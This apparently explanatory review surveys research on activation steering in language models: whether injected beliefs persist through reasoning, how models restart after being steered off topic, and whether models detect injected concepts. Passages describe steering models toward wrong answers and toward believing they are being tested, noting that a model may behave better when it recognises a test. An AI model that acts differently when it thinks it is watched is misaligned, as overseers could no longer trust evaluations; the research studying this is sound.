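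Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to the models' scores on general knowledge or math questions, though continuous steering was stronger in some settings. The brief interventions still used sizeable vectors. Zhu and Zhu chose among strengths from a hundredth to ten times the average length of the model's activations at the steered layer, picking the most effective one that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's normal score.

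Their mathematics explains why a single push may need to be large. Suppose a researcher adds *v* with strength λ at every position in a set *S*, and wants to get the same contribution to one attention head from a single position *j*. If the attention weights stay the same, the strength at *j* has to be

β = λ · (Σᵢ *a*ₜᵢ) / *a*ₜⱼ

where the sum runs over the positions in *S*, and *a*ₜᵢ is again the attention that the current token *t* gives to position *i*. Suppose the steered tokens together receive 0.6 of the attention, and the last prompt token alone receives 0.05. The single push must then be 12 times as strong. If attention to that token drops to 0.01 later in the answer, the factor becomes 60. (These numbers are invented.) In a test on 100 examples, the strength predicted by the formula came closest to matching continuous steering of 128 tokens. But a researcher can set β only once,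 while the strength required changes with every new token. So no single push can imitate continuous steering over a whole answer through the cache alone.

The direct effect of steering may not have to last beyond the first word to change the whole response. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, a model steered at the last prompt token begins with "Sorry" and then refuses the request. That first word is probably the main cause of the rest of the refusal.

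The formatting tests are harder to explain this way. Zhu and Zhu took a vector from math prompts with and without an instruction about the final line, added it at the start, and let the models solve 400 competition problems in up to 4,096 tokens. The early steering still affected how the models wrote the last line. In one version, that line had to give the answer in plain text. The models usually put the answer in a box, so habit alone cannot account for the result. The models have no obvious need to mention the format while reasoning, so the cache could plausibly carry the effect. But the model could also have stated the format early on, or adopted a plainer style that led to a plainer ending. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments cannot distinguish a lasting "belief-like state" from an effect carried by the generated words.

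### How quickly the effect fades

A steering edit can still affect the model one token after it ends, even when it hasn't changed the text. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30. They increased the activation of a single neuron just before the answer and ended the edit before the model processed its first digit. The answer changed from 17 to 15. Both runs wrote "1" first, so when the model chose the second digit, the text was the same and only its stored internal state differed. Replacing the altered cache entries with normal ones removed part of the edit's influence.

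This result shows that the edit can switch the answer, but not that it usually does. Huang and Liu selected the prompt because the answer switched there, and 17 and 15 already had similar probabilities. On another prompt, the edit still shifted the probabilities, but the answer stayed at 17. Every number in the range was a correct reply, so the model had no stored fact it could use to correct the edited answer.

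Vitenko steered a small reasoning model at a single point and measured the effect over a somewhat longer stretch. The method uses two trained helper models, one that describes an activation in words and one that turns a description back into an activation. By editing the description, Vitenko obtained a vector for "the next sentence expresses doubt", and added it once at a paragraph break. Over the next 60 tokens, the share of cases in which the following paragraph opened with doubt rose from 9 to 35 per cent, while a random vector of the same length did not raise it. At breaks where the model was about to write "Wait", an edit towards simply continuing lowered the share from 97 to 74 per cent, so even at the next sentence, this gentle push usually failed to prevent the check.

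Vitenko also tested what remains in the cache after such steering, using 789 answers written with a vector discouraging doubt applied at every paragraph break. Vitenko ran the same text through the model with and without the vector and compared the probability of each token. For the token right after a steered break, the probability typically changed by a factor of 793. For all other tokens, it typically did not change, and 99.1 per cent of them stayed within 20 per cent of their unsteered probability. Because the text was identical in both runs, any difference at these other tokens had to come from the cache.

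On this evidence, steering has a very large effect on the next token but almost none on later tokens, except through the text generated in between. This seems to contradict Yang and Jia, who produced a retraction by altering cache values alone, but the experiments differ. Most words in a solution are predictable whatever the model believes, so an average over nearly two million tokens can hide changes at the few tokens that determine where the solution goes. The remaining 0.9 per cent is still about 17,000 tokens. Vitenko's vector also concerned how to open the next paragraph, which the model decides immediately, whereas a belief about an answer matters whenever the model returns to that answer.

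The steered layer may matter too. Vitenko steered about 70 per cent of the way up the network, which leaves the cache entries below that point unchanged. Yang and Jia began steering at layer 6 of 32 in Llama3.1-8B, which altered the entries in most of the network.

The coin experiment by Li, Wu and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that distance alone does not necessarily erase a steered belief, but the model had no stored knowledge that could restore the original belief. None of the brief-steering experiments tested whether a false factual belief, such as one about Messi's sport, persists from one mention of its subject to the next.

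## Steering at every token of the reasoning

Steering at every token gives an injected belief the best chance of persisting, because the vector reinforces it at each step. But it makes a changed answer harder to interpret, since the vector is still influencing the model as it writes its conclusion.

Cox and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind, which is also the source of the Messi example. They steered the model's expected answer in five instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion.

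### Reading the answer before the reasoning

The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism (a soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone), whether a conclusion follows from a few statements about order, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at that final colon for 500 questions per task. They took the difference between the mean activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no". They shuffled which option was A and which was B so that this difference could not simply represent a letter.

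This direction served as both the probe and the steering vector. The table shows its AUC for predicting the models' answers to 500 new questions per task. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
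| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

On most tasks, the model's eventual answer could be read before it wrote any reasoning. The exception is logical deduction, which is also the task where reasoning helps most. Gemma 2 9B got 65 per cent of these questions right when it had to answer immediately and 90 per cent with a chain of thought, while its score on anachronisms hardly changed. Cox and colleagues conclude that models work out the answers to logic questions while they write, which leaves little to read beforehand.

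That explanation fits the differences between tasks better than the differences between models. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning about logic, yet its answers were the easiest to predict. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUC of the five models. Perhaps a weak model's answers to these questions are partly random, in which case no probe could predict them well.

### Flipping the answer

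Cox and colleagues steered each model only on questions it had answered correctly, always towards the wrong answer. They added the vector at the layer where the probe worked best, at every token after the prompt. They raised the strength in steps of 2, up to a maximum of 20, and stopped early if none of the answers ended in a recognizable choice.

The probe direction flipped more answers than the orthogonal baseline in every combination of model and task. But the baseline also flipped many answers, and as the strength grew, its flip rate generally levelled off at around 50 per cent, the rate expected from random guessing. The gap was widest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where the baseline's random vectors were less disruptive but the probe direction was no more effective than in the smaller models. Much of the flip rate in the smaller models may therefore reflect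 general disruption.

The baseline questions came from the whole test set, including ones the model had got wrong. Models probably change their answers more easily on those questions, so the baseline may be slightly too high, which would make the comparison conservative. A flip counts only if the answer ends in a readable A or B, and unreadable answers become more common as steering strength rises, so the flip rates at high strengths describe only the readable answers.

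### What the models wrote before a flipped answer

Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to sort the flipped answers by their premises and conclusions, giving it the question, the correct answer and the steered model's full response. They tested its consistency by having it grade a random sample of 200 answers a second time.

| Label | False premise | Conclusion follows | First pass | Second pass | Same label twice |
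|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (incoherent reasoning) | yes | no | 108 | 122 | 98 |
| Confabulation | yes | yes | 47 | 41 | 34 |
| Non-entailment | no | no | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Sound reasoning | no | yes | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The two passes agreed on 163 of the 200 answers, or 81.5 per cent. This measures only consistency, because a judge can make the same mistake twice. The "sound" cases must be errors of some kind, because every answer in the sample was wrong. Thirteen of the 47 answers first labeled confabulation were relabeled hallucination on the second pass. For these, GPT-5-mini marked a premise as false both times but changed its answer on whether the conclusion followed.

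Only confabulation looks like reasoning from an injected belief, and it makes up less than a quarter of the first pass. More than half of the flipped answers were incoherent. The sample mixes weak and strong steering, so weak steering alone would probably produce more confabulation relative to incoherence.

Even the confabulated answers do not all contain a false belief about the world. One answers a question in which Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament. The steered model misreads this, writing that it "means Ada finished above Mel", and therefore concludes that Ada could have come first.

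The Messi example does contain a false belief about the world, but that belief may not have come from the vector. Cox and colleagues translated their vectors into words, using the matrix that a model uses to score possible next tokens. Much of the output was gibberish, but the readable words included "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social questions. They interpret the vectors as representing general ideas such as plausibility. A vector for "plausible" need not contain anything about Messi or basketball. The question mentions a free throw, and the model may have supplied whatever premise would make the sentence plausible. Alternatively, steering may have distorted what the model recalls about Messi. Asking the steered model which sport he plays, without mentioning free throws, would help distinguish these explanations. If it answers "football", the injected belief was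 "this sentence is plausible", and the model made up the claim that Messi plays basketball to support it.

The grading also omits self-correction, the outcome that matters most for persistence, because it covers only flipped answers. If a steered model called Messi a basketball player, reconsidered and ended with the right answer, that response would count as unflipped and GPT-5-mini would not grade it. The results therefore show how steered answers go wrong, but not how often a false belief appears and is then corrected.

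### The vector at the answer itself

Cox and colleagues raise the main objection to their own experiment, which is that the vector acts on every token, including the ones that state the final answer. It could make "yes" more likely at the end without changing the reasoning, in which case a flip would not show that any belief had persisted.

Some of the non-entailing answers look like this. A steered model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and that papayas cost more, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible, though its reasoning had not changed. Cox and colleagues use such cases to argue that steering does not have to work through the written reasoning, but they accept that a direct effect on the answer would also produce them.

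Confabulation is better evidence of an earlier effect, because the false premise appears before the answer, but it doesn't show that the premise caused the answer. When the Messi model reaches its conclusion, the text and the vector both push it toward "plausible", and either might have been enough. The text may matter less than it seems, since these models usually gave the same answers when the researchers removed the written reasoning.

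The missing control is to stop steering just before the phrase that introduces the answer. A companion test would let the model reason normally and steer only the answer phrase.

| Tokens that receive the vector | If answers still flip | If they no longer flip |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | The steered text or the altered cache carries the change to the answer | The flips depended on the push at the answer |
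| Answer phrase only | A push at the end is sufficient | The effect on the reasoning was necessary |

The limes answer would probably become correct under the first condition, whereas the Messi answer might stay wrong. If it did, recomputing the cache from the text would show whether the words alone were enough to keep it wrong. Cox and colleagues leave this control to future work. It is practical, because *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) includes runs that steer a model's deliberation but not its final answer, although it steers emotions such as fear rather than beliefs.

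### Letting the push fade

A researcher can also weaken the vector as the answer goes on, so that little of it remains by the end. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, did this on math word problems. The vector represented a step-by-step style of solution, not a belief. It came from a sparse autoencoder, a helper network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each with its own direction. The strength at token *t* was

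α*ₜ* = α · (1 / (1 + ω*t*))^*k*

where α is the initial strength, and ω and *k* control how fast it falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and *k* = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. After a hundred tokens it is 0.003. However long the answer runs, the strengths add up to only about 647. Constant steering at a strength of 200 passes that total at the fourth token.

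With constant steering at a strength of 600, Gemma 2 2B wrote "Since Since Since" and stopped solving problems. At 200, it kept some accuracy but still did worse than with a decaying vector. Fast decay also worked better than slow decay. The best results came from *k* = 3 or 4, depending on the problem set, while values of 1 and 2 lowered accuracy.

The table gives the percentage of grade-school problems (from the GSM8K collection) for which the right number appeared somewhere in the solution.

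| Condition | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| Fading vector | 18.9 | 52.2 |
| No steering, one starting word supplied | 18.4 ("Since") | 51.6 ("to") |
| No steering, eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3 | 69.7 |

A single starting word had almost as much effect as the vector. Xie compares this kind of steering to adding a guiding token to the prompt, and the results support that comparison. The vector apparently changed how the model began, and the rest of the effect came from the model continuing from that text.

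This persistence differs from that of a false belief because nothing in a model's stored knowledge opposes a step-by-step solution, and a good start makes a good continuation more likely. But the same schedule would suit a belief experiment. In a long answer, the vector would be negligible by the time the model reached its conclusion, so steering at that point could not directly cause a flipped answer.

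### A reasoning model that kept its answers

Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The flip rate was negligible compared with the orthogonal baseline, which was also low. The probe was considerably weaker than in the instruction-tuned models, except on anachronisms, where its AUC exceeded 0.9 but steering still failed.

They suggest that a reasoning model mostly works out its answer in the chain of thought. This would explain the three tasks with weak probes, since there was little to steer before the reasoning began, but it does not explain anachronisms. For that task, they add that the early answer may exist but have little influence, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for relying on what it writes.

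The reported results cover only the final answers, so they don't show whether the model corrected itself. Self-correction would require the vector to first instill a false belief, which the model then reasoned its way out of, but the model may never have considered the false answer at all. A high AUC shows that the original answer was readable before the reasoning, but not that steering replaced it.

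The vector was still present when GPT-OSS wrote its final choice, so steering failed even when it acted directly on the answer. But the vector came from the last token before the reasoning, and the model may represent its answer differently after a long deliberation. In that case, resistance at the end would be weak evidence about whether an earlier belief had persisted.

The model's architecture is another possible cause. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of the many small networks in a layer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design called for a different technique. But ordinary steering can affect GPT-OSS. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) added vectors related to flattery and to scheming, and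 both made the model more likely to recognize that it was being evaluated. A vector for a yes-or-no answer might still need a different technique.

Reading the chains of thought would narrow the possibilities. If GPT-OSS first described anachronistic sentences as consistent and later as inconsistent, that would be reversion. If its reasoning looked normal from the first sentence, the vector had failed to inject the belief. Probe readings from layers above the steered one would also help.

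### Reasoning models that did change course

Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They steered each model's decision about whether to call an outside tool, such as a search function or a volume control. Like Cox and colleagues, they took the vector from the last token before the reasoning. They added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated text.

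At the highest steering strengths, 11 to 79 per cent of decisions flipped, depending on the model, the direction and the set of test cases. A true-versus-false vector of similar size, taken from an unrelated logic task, flipped none, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the flips.

Reasoning made Qwen3-4B easier to steer. The model can run with or without a chain of thought, which allows a direct comparison at the highest strength:

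| Steered change | Test set | Flipped with reasoning (%) | Flipped without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards calling a tool | When2Call | 62 | 29 |
| Towards calling a tool | BFCL | 53 | 27 |
| Away from calling a tool | When2Call | 49 | 18 |
| Away from calling a tool | BFCL | 26 | 20 |

If deliberation reliably restored the original decision, the first column of percentages would be lower than the second. However, a longer response also contains more steered tokens, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of repeated injection.

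The reasoning often supported the new decision. In one case, a user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it cannot play music. Under steering, it makes the same observations and does not come to believe that the tool plays songs, but it decides that the correct action is to set the volume to 100. This is closer to non-entailment than to confabulation, although the researchers' categories also include responses that invent facts or user wishes. Steering also usually lengthened the reasoning, which could reflect resistance to the vector or a search for a justification.

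These results show that reasoning models do not always resist steering. They do not contradict the GPT-OSS result, because whether to call a tool is a choice of action that can be a matter of judgment. The GPT-OSS result involved a factual impossibility, a soldier at Iwo Jima having an iPhone.

Steering confidence gives different results again. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: Qwen 3, Olmo 3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. Without steering, the models repeatedly reached an answer, expressed doubt about it and reached it again. They proposed an answer six to ten times per response on average, but 84 to 89 per cent of responses contained only one distinct answer, so most of this checking did not change the answer.

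Cheng and colleagues found a confidence direction by interrupting the reasoning after a proposed answer and having the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The vector was the mean activation for high ratings minus the mean activation for low ratings. Adding it at a single token, right after a proposed answer, lowered the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or something similar by 22 to 34 percentage points. Subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points. A vector derived from numerical ratings therefore also affected doubt in the text.

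They then steered at every token from one of these answers onward. Steering towards confidence removed about four later proposals and 1,300 tokens on average. Steering towards doubt added nearly five proposals and up to about 2,500 tokens. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

Yang and Jia's instruction-tuned models gave up most of their correct answers when steered towards "this answer is wrong". When Cheng and colleagues steered 32-billion-parameter reasoning models towards doubt, the doubt persisted as extra checking, but judging by their accuracy, the models mostly kept their correct answers. Reasoning training alone may not explain this difference, because Yang and Jia's vector concerned correctness and Cheng and colleagues' concerned stated confidence. Cheng and colleagues also did not inject a false answer, which a test of reversion would need.

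### The belief of being tested

Some researchers steer a model's belief about whether it is talking to a real user or being tested. This is closer to a factual belief than confidence or a choice of action is. Developers care about it because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a vector from 16 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They steered four models from the Qwen3 and Olmo3 families during generation, with reasoning switched on where available, and allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens. GPT-5.4 rated each response from 0 (no sign that the model thinks it is being tested) to 3 (the model adapts its behavior to the test).

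Steering towards "test" raised the average rating by as much as 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded erratically and sometimes returned nothing. An increase of 1.5 is large on this scale, since a rating of 2 already means the model openly shows awareness of a test.

The experiment shows that an injected belief about the situation can appear in the written text. It doesn't show how long the belief lasts, because each response received a single rating. A response that mentioned a test in its second sentence and dismissed the idea in its tenth might score the same as one that maintained it throughout. The injected belief was also true, because the prompts came from MASK, an honesty benchmark. Careful reasoning about the situation would therefore have supported it.

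Steering the other way, towards "real user", could in principle show a suppressed belief returning during the reasoning. But without steering, the models almost never mentioned being tested, and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to these prompts had a rating of 0, so Heidari and colleagues found no consistent decrease in the ratings. A better test would need prompts on which a model regularly writes that it is being evaluated, with ratings for successive parts of the chain of thought instead of one for the whole response.

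## Recovery in mid-answer while steering continues

Most of the experiments above graded finished answers, so a model that adopted a false belief and dropped it halfway could look like one that had never adopted it. McKenzie and colleagues looked for recovery within the answer. They steered the topic rather than a belief, and they added the vector at every generated token, so any return to the question had to happen while the steering was still pushing the model off topic. They call such recovery endogenous steering resistance because it comes from the model itself.

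### A probability lesson about body positions

McKenzie and colleagues asked five instruction-tuned models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each steering vector was the direction of a single latent, which is a feature of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of helper network that Xie used. They added each vector at one layer.

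To keep the steered topic irrelevant to each question, the researchers excluded the 100 latents that were most active in the model's normal answers. Where the latents had labels, the researchers also excluded the more abstract half, because models struggle to recognize steering towards an abstract idea as abnormal.

In one case, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards a latent for human body positions. The transcript on their project page begins with advice to stand with your feet together and count how often you feel a "zap" in your body, followed by a similar method for sitting. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", said that these methods were not real, and began to explain how to count possible outcomes. Steering was still active, and the new explanation included a stray reference to Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

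A weak vector has hardly any effect and a very strong one produces gibberish, so the researchers set the strength separately for each latent. They aimed for an average score of 30 on first attempts, with Claude 4.5 Haiku scoring each attempt from 0 to 100 for answering the question and avoiding the steered topic. Few individual attempts scored near 30, because most either stayed largely on the question's topic or derailed completely.

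The judge also divided each answer into attempts, marking a new one only where the model explicitly started over, as in "Wait, that's not right." A restart counted as successful if the last attempt scored higher than the first, even if its score was still low. When four other language models regraded 1,000 of the answers, the judges agreed 90 to 96 per cent of the time on whether an answer contained a restart.

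### One model out of five

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered answers, and it restarted and improved in 3.8 per cent (its success rate). The other models each restarted in at most 1.2 per cent of answers and had success rates below 1 per cent. The judge found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers, so steering must have caused the restarts. Vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a success rate of 3.6 per cent in Llama-3.3-70B, so the effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders.

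The 3.8 per cent is a share of all steered answers, including those that never left the topic. If derailed first attempts scored 0 and the others 90, Llama-3.3-70B's average first-attempt score of 26.3 would mean that about 71 per cent were derailed, and that about 5 per cent of those were followed by successful restarts. The real scores varied more, but the great majority of derailed answers clearly had no successful restart.

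McKenzie and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether Llama-3.3-70B recovers better because of its size or because of its architecture and training. It is the only model of its size among the five, and they also steered it earlier, 41 per cent of the way up the network, compared with 48 to 62 per cent for the others. They chose this layer because it gave clearer recoveries, and they suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to correct the disturbance. They also tried two layers for Gemma 2 27B and kept the one with more recoveries, but its success rate stayed below 1 per cent.

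Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths. In a separate test of ten strengths on Llama-3.3-70B, restarts peaked at 2.7 per cent of answers and successful restarts at 1.0 per cent, both at slightly less than the calibrated strength. This makes sense because weak steering leaves nothing to correct and strong steering makes the model repeat itself. But there were only about 226 answers at each strength, so these peaks represent roughly six restarts, two of them successful. The rates were lower than in the main experiment because every latent received the same strength, which was too strong for some and too weak for others.

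### More restarts without better recovery

Telling Llama-3.3-70B in the prompt to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised the rate of restarts from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent, and of successful restarts from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. About half of restarts succeeded with or without the instruction, so the model tried to recover more often but did not get better at it.

Fine-tuning had a similar result. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers that each contain a digression, an admission of the mistake and a new attempt. In one, an explanation of fractions turns into an account of Roman aqueducts. They trained the model only on the text from the admission onward, so that it would not learn to digress. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the proportion of restarts that succeeded stayed flat.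 The training involved no steering, so the model was not trained to recover while steering continued. Similarly, a model with a steered belief could learn to write "wait, that's not right" more often without becoming more likely to return to its original belief.

The researchers also looked for parts of the network that contribute to restarts. They paired normal answers from Llama-3.3-70B with the wrong questions and identified 26 latents whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. Removing these latents' contribution during steering reduced restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent and successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Removing random latents with similar activity did not reduce either rate (7.9 and 4.2 per cent), so the effect is specific to the chosen set.

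What these latents do is less clear. Only about half of them were more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones. On 20 new questions, removing either that half or the rest seemed to reduce recovery, though the numbers were tiny. Successful restarts fell from 12 in 239 answers to 8 without the first group and 7 without the second. Across 146 successful self-corrections, the full set was 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in answers without a restart, and its activity began to fall before the model wrote "wait". This could be a sign of internal monitoring, but the latents could also be responding to the off-topic words that the model had already written.

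### Reading the off-topic text

To test whether those words are enough, McKenzie and colleagues prefilled the same model's new answers with the openings of its steered, off-topic answers, then let it continue without steering. The cache was clean, so the words were the only remaining trace of the steering.

| Condition | Answers | Restarts (%) | Share of restarts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
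| Unsteered, after 500 characters of off-topic text | 200 | 7.0 | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5 | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3 | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9 | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions | not reported | 2–3 | about 50% |

The model can therefore restart after reading off-topic text, without having to detect any change in its activations. Its recoveries were also much more successful without steering, presumably because the vector no longer interfered with the second attempt.

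The difference in how often the model restarted is less certain. The test needed long stretches of off-topic text, so it left out questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early. This lowers the steered rate, which was 7.4 per cent in the main experiment. There may also be a bias in the other direction. At least 86 per cent of the prefilled answers had no restart either, but some may have returned to the question without comment, which the judge did not count.

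The text a model has already generated can sustain an injected belief, but here it helped the model recover, because advice about standing positions obviously doesn't answer a question about probability.

### Staying on topic afterward

After a restart, the vector still pushes every new token toward the steered topic. The correct text the model has just written may be enough to keep it from returning to that topic. That would fit the toy model described earlier, in which enough contrary sentences outweigh continued steering.

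McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recoveries by Llama-3.3-70B, using a simpler judge that scored only the relevance of the continuation. Steered answers written from scratch scored 8.7 on average. The researchers also had the model continue, under steering, from an on-topic passage that was written without steering and was as long as the text after the original restart. These continuations scored 30.4. The model's original text after its restarts, also written under steering, scored 54.5.

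On-topic text alone raised the score by about 22 points, and a real recovery raised it by about 46, so recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the other half. A passage that rejects the earlier mistake may work better than one that merely stays on topic. Restarting may also involve internal mechanisms such as the 26 latents, or the model may use the steering as a clue about what to avoid.

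Selection could also explain part of the gap. The researchers counted an answer as a recovery only if it improved after a restart, so the 54.5 comes from continuations chosen partly because they went well. The other two scores come from new continuations, whether or not they went well. A fairer test would cut each answer just after "Wait, I made a mistake!", generate many steered continuations from that point, and average all their scores.

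### Can a model notice the injection itself?

Before any odd text appears, a model might also notice that someone has changed its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added a vector for a concept such as bread from just before the question until the end of the answer.

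A response counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the injected word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 passed this test and named the right concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It reported nothing unusual in 100 trials without an injection.

Some of the failures look more like the restarts in Llama. After an injection of "amphitheaters" in a late layer, Opus 4.1 first denied noticing anything. It then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", wrote "wait, that's odd", and reported an injected thought. Reading the misplaced word could have been enough to cause this correction.

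The warning in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept. Ordinary steering experiments don't include even this general question.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, later repeated the experiment on two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts and with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of readable answers and Llama in 32 per cent, but they named the right concept in no more than 14 and 13 per cent. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four. Stopping the steering before Qwen began to answer hardly changed how often it reported an injection,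 but with injections in the middle and later layers, it named the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it. That would be of limited use for recovering a belief, since it would not show which of the model's sentences is false.

Even the "yes" answers may not show that the model detected the injection. According to *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any yes-or-no question, and this accounts for all its apparent detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same bias in small open models but cautions that larger ones may differ. Lindsey found no such bias in Opus 4.1. Lederman and Mahowald found that at many layers Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, although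 at some layers it clearly reported its own more often.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives evidence that Gemma 3 27B's reports of steering reflect more than a bias. Some of the model's features produce a default "no", and injected vectors activate earlier features that suppress these "no" features. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 11 to 64 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7 per cent. A model's failure to report steering is therefore weak evidence that the steering went undetected.

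Such a model may not be detecting steering itself, though. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. They could not distinguish these trials from steered ones even when the researchers offered "manipulated prompt" as a possible answer. Singh and colleagues argue that the models may just be sensitive to anything irregular. The same sensitivity could make a model restart after off-topic text, even if it has no mechanism for detecting steering.

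An injection can also leave a trace that a model uses later, though whether the trace shows up in the answer depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the researchers stopped steering before they asked the model about the injection, so only the cache could carry the injected concept forward. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such a trace, the model reported an injection in 39.9 per cent of cases, with 0.8 per cent false alarms. When the prompt included a poetic document instead, the injection made the model less likely to answer "yes".

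### When steering makes an error look intended

Steering may also make a model less likely to disown a mistake. In another experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 what word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but filled in an unrelated word, "bread", as the model's answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey injected "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. Injecting "bread" after the word had appeared did not have this effect. So the model seems to judge whether it meant to say a word partly from what it represented beforehand.

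This may help explain why Llama-3.3-70B restarted less often under steering than after prefilled text. When steering produces a sentence, the cache also holds matching activations, which a prefilled sentence lacks. The explanation is speculative, because Lindsey used a different model and asked it directly about the word. If it is correct, a model steered into writing "Messi is a basketball player" would be less likely to question the sentence than one whose answer was prefilled with it. Experiments that plant false sentences in a model's reasoning would then overestimate how often it recovers from steering.

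### From a wrong topic to a false belief

Announced self-correction is likely to be rarer for a false belief than for an irrelevant topic, at least in models of this kind. Advice about body positions is clearly off topic in an answer about probability, but "Messi is a basketball player" is a relevant and fluent reply to a question about Messi. Nothing in the question shows that the reply is false, so the model has to retrieve the right sport from stored knowledge to detect the error. The steering vectors may also be harder to detect. Cox and colleagues interpreted theirs as representing general ideas such as plausibility, and McKenzie and colleagues avoided abstract ideas because models rarely recognize them as out of place.

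In the closest test on facts, Rivera and Africa (2025, *Steering Awareness*) trained models to report injected concepts and then steered them towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. The table compares the models before and after this training. The second column gives the percentage of injections that the trained models reported in a separate test.

| Model | Injections reported after training (%) | Steered wrong answer, before training (%) | Steered wrong answer, after training (%) |
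|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8 | 14.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5 | 24.2 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3 | 33.0 | 42.6 |

Every model became easier to steer after training, partly because strong steering had made the original models incoherent, whereas the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also did general damage. Gemma 2 9B, which had the largest increase in steerability, fell from 83 to 13 per cent on grade-school math problems. The results therefore show that the ability to detect steering does not automatically protect a model, but not that it makes a model more vulnerable. They also count only whether the wrong answer appeared, not whether a model would have corrected it in a longer response.

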